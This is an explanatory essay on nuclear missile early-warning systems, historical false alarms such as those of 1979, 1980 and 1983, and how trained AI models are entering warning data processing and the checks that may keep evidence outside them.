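# Non-AI checks on nuclear attack warnings and what they cost in decision time

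## How a missile warning reaches the person who decides

Early warning of nuclear attack relies on sensors, software, people and procedures to detect a missile launch and report whether it is an attack. It is the first stage of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning, decide and send orders to nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) for the think tank IST, reports that American NC3 links, by some estimates, more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They all serve the president, who alone can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons.

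The United States has released more documents about its warning system than any other nuclear-armed state, so most public information is about the American system. That information is incomplete, and some of it is old. The fullest description of the crisis conferences dates from 1980. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces) is more recent, but the public version has passages blacked out, and a newer version may have replaced it.

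### From a hot plume to an assessment

When a missile leaves a silo in Russia, its engines emit hundreds of kilowatts of infrared radiation, enough for satellites to detect from very great distances, according to *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 Office of Technology Assessment study of how to protect American land-based missiles. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and long-standing critic of rapid-launch plans, estimated in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) that the engines burn for four to seven minutes and that satellites first detect the missile about one minute after launch. His timeline is an unofficial reconstruction.

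Public sources describe how an older generation of satellites, the Defense Support Program, detects a missile's plume. Each satellite spins once every ten seconds, sweeping more than 6,000 detector cells across the face of the Earth, according to the AU Space Primer's *Missile Warning Systems* (2003). A cell that passes over a hot source produces a signal proportional to the source's intensity. The satellite digitises the signal and sends it to a ground station, where computers pick out possible launches and a crew evaluates the reports before releasing them. The program's successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, was the core of the space layer by 2011.

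The 2011 instruction divides the work that follows into three roles, which Hayes (2026) describes in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (NUDET is short for nuclear detonation). Detection, one of the three, means distinguishing a real event from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and satellites already known to be in orbit. The Cold War system did this by comparing each new infrared signature with those of Soviet missiles it had observed before, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated a run of false alerts.

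In the next step, discrimination, analysts and software use the missile's location, heading and other characteristics to separate events that threaten American interests from those that don't. Under the instruction, a missile event counts as a threat if it could endanger Hawaii, North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of North America's coast, or US forces, allies or national security interests. Planned American and Canadian launches have their own category. This sorting is crude early in the flight. The Office of Technology Assessment expected satellites to need several more minutes of observation to give even a very rough idea of the targets.

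The third role, notification, is sending the result to command centres by computer link or voice. The message has to convey who launched what, when and where.

The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns both governments of attack on North America, is then responsible for assessing the warning. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how NORAD's command director during the Cold War immediately contacted sensor sites around the world to find out whether a report was valid. In Blair's timeline, the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must state their confidence that North America is under threat (none, medium or high) by about four minutes after launch, using satellite data alone. Ground radars detect an intercontinental missile only in mid-flight, some minutes later. Their data provide the second part of what warning staff call dual phenomenology,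 which is confirmation by two sensor types that rely on different physical effects.

### The conferences

In 1980 four command posts watched for attack: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate site in Maryland. When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, they opened a formal conference. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference.

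A missile display conference connected the duty officers. The command posts held thousands of these conferences, most of them routine. Each ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the available data showed a threat to North America.

If he thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The conference also ordered the first steps to protect the forces, so even at this level an adversary might notice activity such as a command aircraft taking off.

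A missile attack conference brought in all senior personnel, including the president. As of October 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

A case from March 1980 shows how the middle level works. The Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, which was not unusual. But the area where one missile might come down, called its "fan", included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Pentagon's command centre convened a threat assessment conference at 21:32, according to a memo held by the National Security Archive, a nongovernmental publisher of declassified records. SAC had changed its readiness two minutes earlier, and the president's airborne command post began to roll as the conference opened. The conference ended after five minutes, because both missiles turned out to be heading for Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. (The senators list what appears to be the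 same event under the following day, and count four missiles, while the memo mentions two tracks.) The initial data came from a real launch, and the only error was the inferred target, which a few more minutes of flight corrected.

Much less is public about what replaced these conferences. The 2011 instruction, as Hayes quotes it, refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences. The names suggest a similar series of escalating steps, but the quoted passage does not specify who takes part or what triggers each conference.

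In Blair's account, the command centre notifies the president if confidence is medium or high, and adds whichever advisers it can reach to the call. By tradition it first asks the Secretary of Defense for approval, but it goes straight to the White House if the secretary is unavailable. STRATCOM shares the duty to notify, however, and its commander might telephone the president directly. The STRATCOM commander then briefs the president on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, and recommends a response. Other advisers only listen unless the president asks for their views, and in exercises and real events some have failed to join the call in time. To order a launch, the president names an option and proves his or her identity with a code, and the Pentagon's war room sends the order to the crews.

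On Blair's timeline, the president's briefing begins at nine minutes and the radars begin to report at ten to fifteen. Discussion of a response can therefore start before the radars, the second sensor, have confirmed an attack.

### Flight times

How much of this can happen before impact depends on the missile.

| Missile and target | Launch to impact | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental, from Soviet silos to missile fields in the central United States | About 30 minutes | Office of Technology Assessment; Hart and Goldwater give the same figure |
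| Submarine-launched, to the central United States | 8 to 15 minutes | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Submarine-launched, to coastal targets such as Washington | 5 to 10 minutes | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Regional, over 1,000 km | About 7.5 minutes | Illustrative arithmetic, explained below |

The submarine figures are for boats close to American shores, where Soviet boats could go in 1981. A launch from farther away would give more warning.

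The 2011 instruction describes the flight times of regional missiles only as "relatively short", but a rough calculation can estimate them. If we ignore the Earth's curvature, air resistance and the time the engine burns, a missile fired over a distance R on the path that needs the least speed stays up for √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration of gravity. That comes to about seven and a half minutes for 1,000 km and a little over five for 500 km. Real flight times differ somewhat, but a state whose nuclear-armed rival is a neighbour can't copy a procedure designed around half an hour.

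Intercontinental missiles take about half an hour to arrive, but an attacker could send submarine missiles ahead of them to destroy radars, command posts and communications. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States might have full use of its warning system for only a short time, however long the remaining missiles took to arrive.

### Launch under attack

Missile silos don't move, so an attacker can map and target them. A president who waits for the incoming warheads to arrive may lose the missiles in the silos. The Office of Technology Assessment put the deadline for ordering their launch at a few minutes before impact, because crews must receive, decode and authenticate the order, and the last missile must fly clear of the explosions. Decision time is the time between a usable assessment of the attack and that deadline.

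Firing before the deadline is called launch under attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as the execution of the war plan's forces after warning of a strategic nuclear attack on the United States and before the first impact. Many writers use "launch on warning" to mean the same thing. According to the National Security Archive's documentary history of the policy (2019), Blair distinguished the two, saying that SAC reserved "launch under attack" for a response that waited for confirmation that an attack was under way.

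American officials debated launching missiles on warning of an attack years before the war plan included that option. Radars gave the United States about fifteen minutes' warning from the early 1960s, and the satellites of the early 1970s nearly doubled that. In the same years, officials came to fear that the Soviet SS-9 missile, once it carried several accurate warheads, could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a member of the US arms-control delegation, said the United States could acquire a first-strike capability, launch on warning, or replace its land-based missiles with sea-based ones. He thought launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. Harold Brown, another member of the delegation, thought the ability to launch on warning would make a Soviet attack on the silos unattractive. Brown later became Secretary of Defense, and on 1 October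 1979 a launch-under-attack option entered the war plan, covering only Minuteman missiles. Planners added bombers and submarine missiles to the option during the 1980s.

The argument for launch on warning was always mainly about deterrence. If Soviet planners could not be sure of catching the missiles in their silos, they had less reason to try. This could work even if no American president would actually launch on warning, as long as the United States had the capability and the Soviets had some doubt about whether it would be used. President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning took roughly this position, saying that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an irrevocable manner but would leave Moscow uncertain.

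Critics inside the government opposed launch under attack as a plan of action. A 1978 Pentagon study conceded that a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate, but held that policy should not require him to. William Odom, a White House military adviser, wrote in the autumn of 1979 that the warning system was not good enough to establish that US silos were under attack, and that the planned strike would in any case hit empty Soviet silos. A few weeks later, NORAD's computers showed a mass raid that did not exist. George W. Bush criticised high alert as a candidate, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture.

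The decision depends mainly on how much the silo missiles matter. Submarines can survive an attack by hiding in the open ocean, and *Small Submarine Basing of MX* gives this as the reason for putting strategic missiles on them. A president who expects the submarines at sea to survive can wait for better evidence and still retaliate. RAND analysts argued in 1975 that saving the land-based missiles was not important enough to require a decision to launch under attack, and they seem to have been right about retaliation.

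Submarines do not remove the pressure entirely, because someone must survive and still be able to send them an order. A 1981 Pentagon report in the National Security Archive collection considered a scenario in which the command system came under attack 3.5 minutes after the first submarine-launched missile broke the surface. It found no combination of equipment and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order.

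### Two opposite errors

Any warning system can raise a false alarm, reporting an attack that is not happening, or miss a real attack by failing to report or confirm it in time. Adjusting the same equipment to reduce one error tends to increase the other.

Harmless events and missile launches can look alike, so no reporting threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed launches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computer scores every hot spot for its resemblance to a missile plume. Harmless sources average 0 and real launches average 3, and the scores for each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the system reports everything above 2, it flags about 2% of the harmless sources and misses about 16% of the launches. With a threshold of 1, it flags about 16% of the harmless sources and misses about 2% of the launches. Hart and Goldwater called the balance a continuing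 problem, and the 2011 instruction treats the rate of anomalous reports as something operators can adjust but never eliminate.

The United States balances speed against accuracy differently depending on the missile threat. Commanders facing regional missiles accept more false reports in exchange for speed, a strategy the instruction calls "assured" warning. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires warning that is unambiguous as well as timely. Hayes considers that requirement close to delusional because real information is usually degraded, and the Kuril case partly supports his view.

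More evidence, such as another satellite sweep, a radar track or a call to a sensor site, can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. But evidence takes time to arrive, and the Office of Technology Assessment observed that the more complete a sensor's information is, the later in the attack it comes. If confirmation arrives after the deadline for launch, the effect on the launch decision is the same as if the attack had been missed.

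Trained models are attractive at this point because they might extract more from the early data. STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress calls AI central to modernising NC3, including data collection and processing, but leaves the final decision on nuclear use to humans. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false alarms and speed up confirmation by combining data from several sensors. They infer this from official statements and outside research, and are not describing equipment in service.

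A model in that position would work near the start of the chain, in detection and discrimination, and everyone later in the chain would see the evidence as the model had sorted it. Human judgement at the end does not by itself correct an error made at the start. To correct such an error, some evidence has to reach the decision maker through a non-AI channel, a route in which no trained model selects, interprets or summarises it. Waiting for that evidence has a speed penalty, which is the decision time lost compared with acting on the fastest assessment alone. The questions are therefore which checks should stay outside the AI and how many minutes each would take.

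## How past false alarms were caught

Past false alarms are the only direct evidence of what warning crews do when a display shows an attack that isn't happening. Five are known in enough detail to trace from first alarm to dismissal. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best documented, because the government has released memos that officials wrote within days. Public accounts of the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 rest mostly on interviews and press reports, so their timings are less reliable.

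The evidence that could show each alarm was false depended on where the error began. In 1979 and 1980, it began in NORAD's computers while the sensors worked normally. In 1960 and 1983, a sensor registered something natural as missiles. In 1995, a radar correctly tracked a rocket, but the radar's operators did not recognise it.

### Errors in NORAD's computers

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official account. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, so they began the alerting procedures, and the Pentagon's command centre opened a threat assessment conference, the middle of the three conference levels.

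The same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon, but those two posts also received data directly from some of the sensors. Within 60 seconds, officials there noticed that the sensor data did not match the picture. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites were working and showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles. The conference declared the alarm false in under six minutes.

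By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert that day. Brown had a reason to reassure the president, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) supports his account, because its narrative of the November alarm mentions only the fighters and the command aircraft.

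Nobody fully explained how the simulation got onto the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and in March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money.

The false alarms of 1980 began in a message that NORAD sent continuously to other command posts to check that the communications lines were open. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent integrated circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

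*False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980) contains Brown's minute-by-minute account. On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. Early on 3 June it showed two submarine missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes SAC sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. At six minutes the display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. At twelve minutes the Pentagon's screens began to show missiles too, and the duty officer opened a missile display conference. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's screens showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. He escalated to a threat assessment conference, which ended 32 minutes after the first false display. SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

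Evidence that the alarm was false was available almost from the start. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose display was clear because its data took another route. Hart and Goldwater found that the crews had three grounds for disbelief: the sensors reported nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. The remaining time went on finding the source of the false data and formally closing the incident. The duty officer called the higher conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but Pacific Command followed its standing procedure for such conferences and launched its airborne command post.

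On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault recurred. A program installed after the first alarm to stop such messages did not stop this one. SAC's crews started their engines again, although NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. The SAC alert ended after 17 minutes. The faulty circuit was probably the cause, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had not been able to make it fail again in tests.

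The repairs mainly made it easier to compare sources. NORAD changed the format of the line-check message and added a screen that showed its staff what it was sending to the other posts, which they could not see before. A White House fact sheet held by the National Security Archive describes "Voice Tell", a secure telephone link over which the centres could overrule a false computer display. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, records that SAC would also wait to ready its crews until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence or SAC had direct sensor data. This wait would leave SAC less time to respond if the attack were real.

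One well-known story could date from either year. According to Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, Brzezinski said that Odom called him at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles on their way, then called again to raise the figure to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom told him it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive follows Gates in dating the story to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June alarm fits the details better, since it began at 2:26 a.m., lasted half an hour and produced displays of 200 and 2,020 missiles. But Gates says exercise tapes caused the alarm, which fits only November.

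In both years the direct sensor feeds were the main way the false alarms were caught, but not every command post received all of them. The satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data to all four command posts, but the other radars sent data only to NORAD. SAC therefore could not check a false report of intercontinental missiles against the radar that had supposedly detected them.

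### Sensors that picked up something else

A direct feed doesn't help if the sensor is wrong. In October 1960, a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from a missile 5,000 km away takes about 0.03 seconds, and one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. If the radar sends more pulses before the moon's echo returns, it can match that echo to a later pulse and calculate a distance that is far too short.

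The National Security Archive covers this case in one sentence, reporting that the staff quickly understood the error. In the usual account, NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York for the United Nations. An attack while he was there made little sense. The story is plausible but less well documented than the later American alarms.

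Soviet records published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that in 1983 senior figures in the military, the intelligence services and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Soviet satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Before ground radars could have confirmed or ruled out an attack, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellite's sensors.

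Petrov's reasons vary between interviews. In 1999 he told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that he had a gut feeling, that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, and that he distrusted the new satellite system. He decided about five minutes into the alarm and put the odds at even. In a 2013 BBC interview he added that the high confidence level the computer reported had made him suspicious, and that radar operators had told him they saw nothing. He waited 23 minutes before he was sure that nothing had happened. These reasons are compatible, but they support different checks. One is to compare the warning with how an enemy would be likely to attack, and another is to consult a second sensor, as he did with the radar operators.

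It is also unclear how much depended on the duty officer. Hoffman reported that the alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single officer could have started a war, because a launch decision required confirmation from several systems. This is probably right about the procedure, but we still don't know how the General Staff would have reacted if he had confirmed the attack.

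On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile fired from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The alert went as far as President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers tracking the rocket saw within several minutes (about eight in some accounts) that it was heading away from Russia.

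Writers disagree about how serious the 1995 alarm was. Some treat it as the closest any leader has come to a launch decision on a false warning. Sceptics in Moscow took Yeltsin's remark as an attempt to distract the public from the war in Chechnya. Analysts also disagree about what reassured the General Staff. Some think that Russian satellites did so by showing no launches from American silos, while others credit only the radar track. Either way, the most useful document would have been a routine notification, but someone failed to pass it on.

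| Alarm | What produced it | What contradicted it | Who obtained that evidence | Minutes to dismissal | Set in motion meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Moon echoes in a Greenland radar | Implausibility of an attack; reportedly, Khrushchev's presence in New York | NORAD officers | Short, but no reliable figure | An attack report; little else is documented |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack on NORAD's live display | Satellites and radars showed no launches | Officers at SAC, the Pentagon and NORAD | Doubts within 1; dismissed in under 6 | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
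| 3 June 1980 | Faulty circuit in NORAD's communications equipment | No sensor detections; illogical and inconsistent numbers | Officers at SAC, the Pentagon and NORAD | Doubts within minutes; conference ended at 32 | Bomber crews started engines; Pacific command aircraft took off |
| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds, seen by a Soviet satellite | Too few missiles; no radar detections | Petrov and, in one account, radar operators | About 5 to Petrov's judgement; about 23 to certainty | Automatic alert to the General Staff |
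| 25 January 1995 | Norwegian research rocket | Track leading away from Russia; perhaps satellite data | Russian radar and command staff | Several; often given as about 8 | Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, by his own account |

### How often duty officers dismissed an alarm

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often alarms occur. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, contains the best public figures, which NORAD supplied.

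| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

The routine conferences dealt with harmless detections and changes to the sensors, so they should not count as dismissed attacks. The 999 conferences on possible threats are more informative. If each of the six threat assessment conferences followed from one of these, duty officers resolved the other 993, or 99.4%, without calling in more senior people.

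The number of conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold in six years, but the danger did not necessarily rise too. Marsh attributes the growth to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. A change of procedure may also explain why no threat assessment conferences were recorded after 1980. By 1985, if a sensor site did not confirm a warning, NORAD's commander would probably look for a computer fault before calling one.

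Even the total of six is open to dispute. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), which Odom wrote that day, describes the alarm as contained below that level.

At least two of the six also do not fit Marsh's thesis, which treats them all as false alarms that ended when the sensor site reported no sign of a launch. The conference of March 1980 followed real Soviet launches, and in October 1979 the site itself caused the error when a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described being on the call while NORAD repeated that it had high confidence in the system, with four or five minutes left. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer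 should have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He held back because no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted time of impact passed.

A sensor's position could also give reason to doubt its warning. On 21 June 1978, a computer error at a radar in North Dakota led to a seven-minute conference. Odom (1978) explained in *Daily Report Item* that this radar was among the last in the warning sequence, so other sensors should have detected a real attack first.

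No comparable series for recent years is public. The 2011 STRATCOM instruction sets ten measures of effectiveness for analysing theatre missile warnings, but Hayes notes that they are blacked out in the released version. Blair wrote in the 1990s that failures of the warning system continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. RAND later studied how a nuclear war could start by mistake and found no consistently used American method for assessing that risk.

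### What the near misses prove

Brown thought the November 1979 alarm was mostly good news because the system carried the same information by several routes, and people compared them and corrected the error before it could spread. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about June 1980. They found that people had correctly evaluated the false data the machines produced, and that the country was never close to launching. The conference counts give this view some support, since almost every ambiguous detection went no further than the duty officers.

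Brown became less confident after the June alarms. He told Carter that the situation was very serious, though he still trusted the human safeguards. GAO testified in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The political scientist Scott Sagan is the best-known critic of the reassuring view. According to the National Security Archive's summary, his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) argued that the outcome depended partly on circumstances, and that officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse if the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Sagan also thought that officials learned too little, because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and ignored faults in the design of the command system. He saw such accidents as normal in complex systems and thought that extra safeguards can create new ones.

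The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit Sagan's argument well. The November 1979 alarm came from a test of the warning computers, and the June 1980 alarms came from a message meant to check the lines. The conference that was supposed to end the 3 June alarm led to another aircraft taking off. Engineers set off the 6 June alarm while looking for the cause of the 3 June one. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers could see an American alert and respond in kind, a defence official would not rule out a chain reaction.

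People caught these errors under fairly favourable conditions, with working sensors and displays that contradicted one another, but I don't think this means the checks failed. Petrov's case is some evidence that a person can reject an alarm in a tense year, but it is one case, and he put his chances of being right at no better than even.

Because there were no real attacks, the record of false alarms cannot show whether the crews could tell a false alarm from a real one. A crew that dismissed every alarm would have had an equally good record. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

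The sample is also smallest at the most important step, escalation from a threat assessment conference to a missile attack conference with the president. None of the six threat assessment conferences escalated. But if each had an independent 39% chance of doing so, there would still be about a 5% chance that none would, so the record cannot rule out a high failure rate at this step.

Selection also biases the record of false alarms, because if one had caused a nuclear war, there might be few historians left to document it. Anyone able to study the record will therefore tend to find that every alarm ended safely, whether the risk was small or large. This matters less at lower levels, where a duty officer's mistake alerts a general and leaves a memo that historians can study. So there is fairly good evidence that duty officers usually dismissed ambiguous detections in peacetime, but much less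 about what a president would do with an alarm that got past them.

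## What AI does in early warning and how it can be wrong

Computers have sorted missile warning data for decades, mostly by rules that engineers wrote. A program might raise an alert when a hot spot exceeds a set brightness and moves like a rocket. American systems still work partly this way. According to Saltini and colleagues, they send initial alerts automatically when the data cross preset thresholds, and algorithms in the network that combines the sensor feeds characterise the possible threat.

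A trained model instead gets its rules from many past examples, such as tracks labelled real or false. A learning procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's outputs fit the labels. A large model can have millions of these numbers, and often nobody can explain why they produce a particular answer.

Some writers call both kinds of software AI. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, distinguish "rules-based AI", such as an aircraft autopilot, from machine learning. They cite a prediction by three other analysts that nuclear systems would probably use the rules-based kind, because the consequences of failure would be so severe. Keeping the term AI for trained models is more useful, because the two kinds fail in different ways.

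The boundary is a little blurred, because engineers also study past launches when they choose a threshold. The practical difference is that an engineer can work out beforehand what a threshold will do with any input. Outsiders often can't tell which kind a system uses. Combat Forces Command, the Space Force organisation that accepted a new long-range radar in Alaska in December 2025, describes the radar's software only as "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms".

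### Five tasks for a trained model

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Intended gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing false tracks | Speed, altitude, shape and motion of each tracked object | A label: probably real or probably false | Fewer false tracks for operators to examine |
| Matching infrared signatures | The plume's infrared signal and records of earlier launches | The most likely missile type, or no match | More reliable identification early in flight |
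| Fusing sensor data | Satellite and radar tracks, sometimes with intelligence reports | One combined picture, often with a confidence score | Faster confirmation and fewer false alarms |
| Spotting faulty sensors | A sensor's readings over time | A warning that the sensor may be unreliable | Fewer alarms caused by broken equipment |
| Summarising for commanders | The combined picture, intelligence and the state of the forces | A short text or display, perhaps with response options | Less time spent reading and briefing |

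Removing false tracks is the best documented of these uses. The Space Force tracks more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one, according to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an announcement by the service's purchasing arm. That is about one event every seven minutes, but only five or six real ones a month. Very few of the false events are ever reported as attacks, but operators have to deal with them all.

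The announcement describes software that examines dozens of features of each track and labels it real or false in real time. In a trial on more than 100,000 past tracks, it removed 80% of the false tracks without discarding any real event. If it did as well in service, operators would still receive an event about every 33 minutes, with about 240 false events for each real one.

Northrop Grumman developed the software, and accounts of it differ. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, repeats the 80% figure, but Northrop Grumman claims 70% on its *Ground Systems* page. More importantly, the accounts differ on what happens to tracks that the software classifies as false. Sodders describes fewer false events reaching operators, whereas a company executive told C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, in January 2024 that the software would still show the operator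 a doubtful track and leave the decision to them. An operator can overrule the software if it only labels tracks, but may never learn about a track that it removes.

The Cold War system already matched signatures by comparing new plumes with recorded Soviet ones. A trained model might recognise a match through clouds or from an odd angle, where a simple comparison fails. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an overview for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, presents this as something AI could do.

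Agahi also suggests that a model could recognise faulty sensors from unusual patterns in their readings, and notes that technical failures caused several past alarms. Such a model would have helped less than it might seem in 1979 and 1980, because the sensors were working. In wartime, it could also mistake an attack on a satellite or radar for a breakdown, and lead the crew to ignore the sensor whose readings mattered most.

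Fusion and summarising come later in the chain, so their mistakes are harder to trace. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend courses of action within moments, though command centres already have conventional software that presents options. A language model could add a written account of the situation. But language models sometimes invent plausible details, and a commander reading a three-sentence summary can't see which sensor each sentence came from.

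### What is in service

The strongest public claim that American missile warning already uses trained models concerns FORGE, a new ground system that processes data from infrared satellites. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted its processing software on 23 September 2025. The developer, SciTec (2025), announced that the software had "AI/ML throughout the stack" and could detect more and stealthier threats sooner. In a later release about adding another satellite's data, SciTec again described using AI and machine learning to process data in real time.

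Neither official account mentions AI. Space Operations Command, which runs the squadron, credits the software with better speed and accuracy, and Space Systems Command, which bought it, cites faster detection and longer tracking. SciTec has a commercial reason to emphasise AI, but it also wrote the software and should know what is in it. Trained models are therefore probably used somewhere in the satellite processing, though the public can't tell which steps they perform or whether any of them can discard a track.

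The Space Force planned to accept Northrop Grumman's false-track software for operations by early 2025, after spending $5.4 million, but does not seem to have announced that it did.

The most ambitious and least advanced plan is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Proposals are due on 24 September 2026. The unit wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports, and attributes events to specific actors or weapons. The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Its alerts would include confidence scores and could go to a human analyst or directly into automated command systems.

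The call for proposals does not mention nuclear warning, and it does not show that a working product exists. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places it in the context of regional missile defence, where overworked crews must decide how to use scarce interceptors. A false alarm there might waste an interceptor, so a model that is good enough for that job may not be good enough to inform a nuclear decision. But the same satellites serve both purposes, and software bought for one could easily spread to the other.

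Radar processing may be moving in the same direction. An award abstract in Inknowvation, a database of research grants, describes work on using AI to filter harmless objects out of missile-defence radar data. The contractor had tried its prototype on a substitute problem and planned to test it on real measurements. The abstract, which the Pentagon cleared for release in 2020, is evidence only of research.

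There is no public evidence that large language models made by commercial laboratories process missile warnings. Saltini and colleagues point out that OpenAI has supplied models to researchers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and they think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated into NC3. That inference is weak because weapons laboratories do a great deal of research unrelated to warning.

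Evidence about China and Russia is thinner still. Saltini and colleagues observe that China has less old equipment to replace and so could adopt new technology quickly. Hruby and Miller report Chinese military interest in machines that support human decisions, and Russian interest mainly in autonomous robots and vehicles. These findings concern opportunity and general military priorities, so they don't establish whether either country uses a trained model in its warning system. Because both countries are so secretive, the lack of direct evidence doesn't rule it out.

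### Too few examples

A model learns from examples, and there are no examples of a nuclear missile attack. There are many examples of launches, including missile tests, space launches and shorter-range missiles fired in regional wars, so a model can learn to recognize a launch far more reliably than an attack. An attack might involve hundreds of missiles at once, from unexpected places, while some of the sensors were themselves under attack.

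Hruby and Miller explain that developers can fill gaps with simulated data. For a new or rarely tested missile, they can simulate how the rocket burns and calculate its signature. Simulating the failure of a warning system is harder because few failures have occurred to base the simulation on. In both cases the model learns the simulator's assumptions, and testing it on more data from the same simulator won't reveal errors in those assumptions.

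Even for ordinary launches, a perfect test score may prove little. If a filter's true miss rate is p, the chance that it misses none of n real launches in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so a filter with a perfect score could still have a miss rate as high as 3/n.

Sodders does not report how many of the 100,000 tracks in the Northrop trial were real. If the share was the same as in daily operations, about 83 were real, and the filter could still miss about 3.6% of real launches. If the developers deliberately included 10,000 real tracks, the share it could miss falls to 0.03%. These numbers are illustrative, and both percentages assume that future launches resemble past ones.

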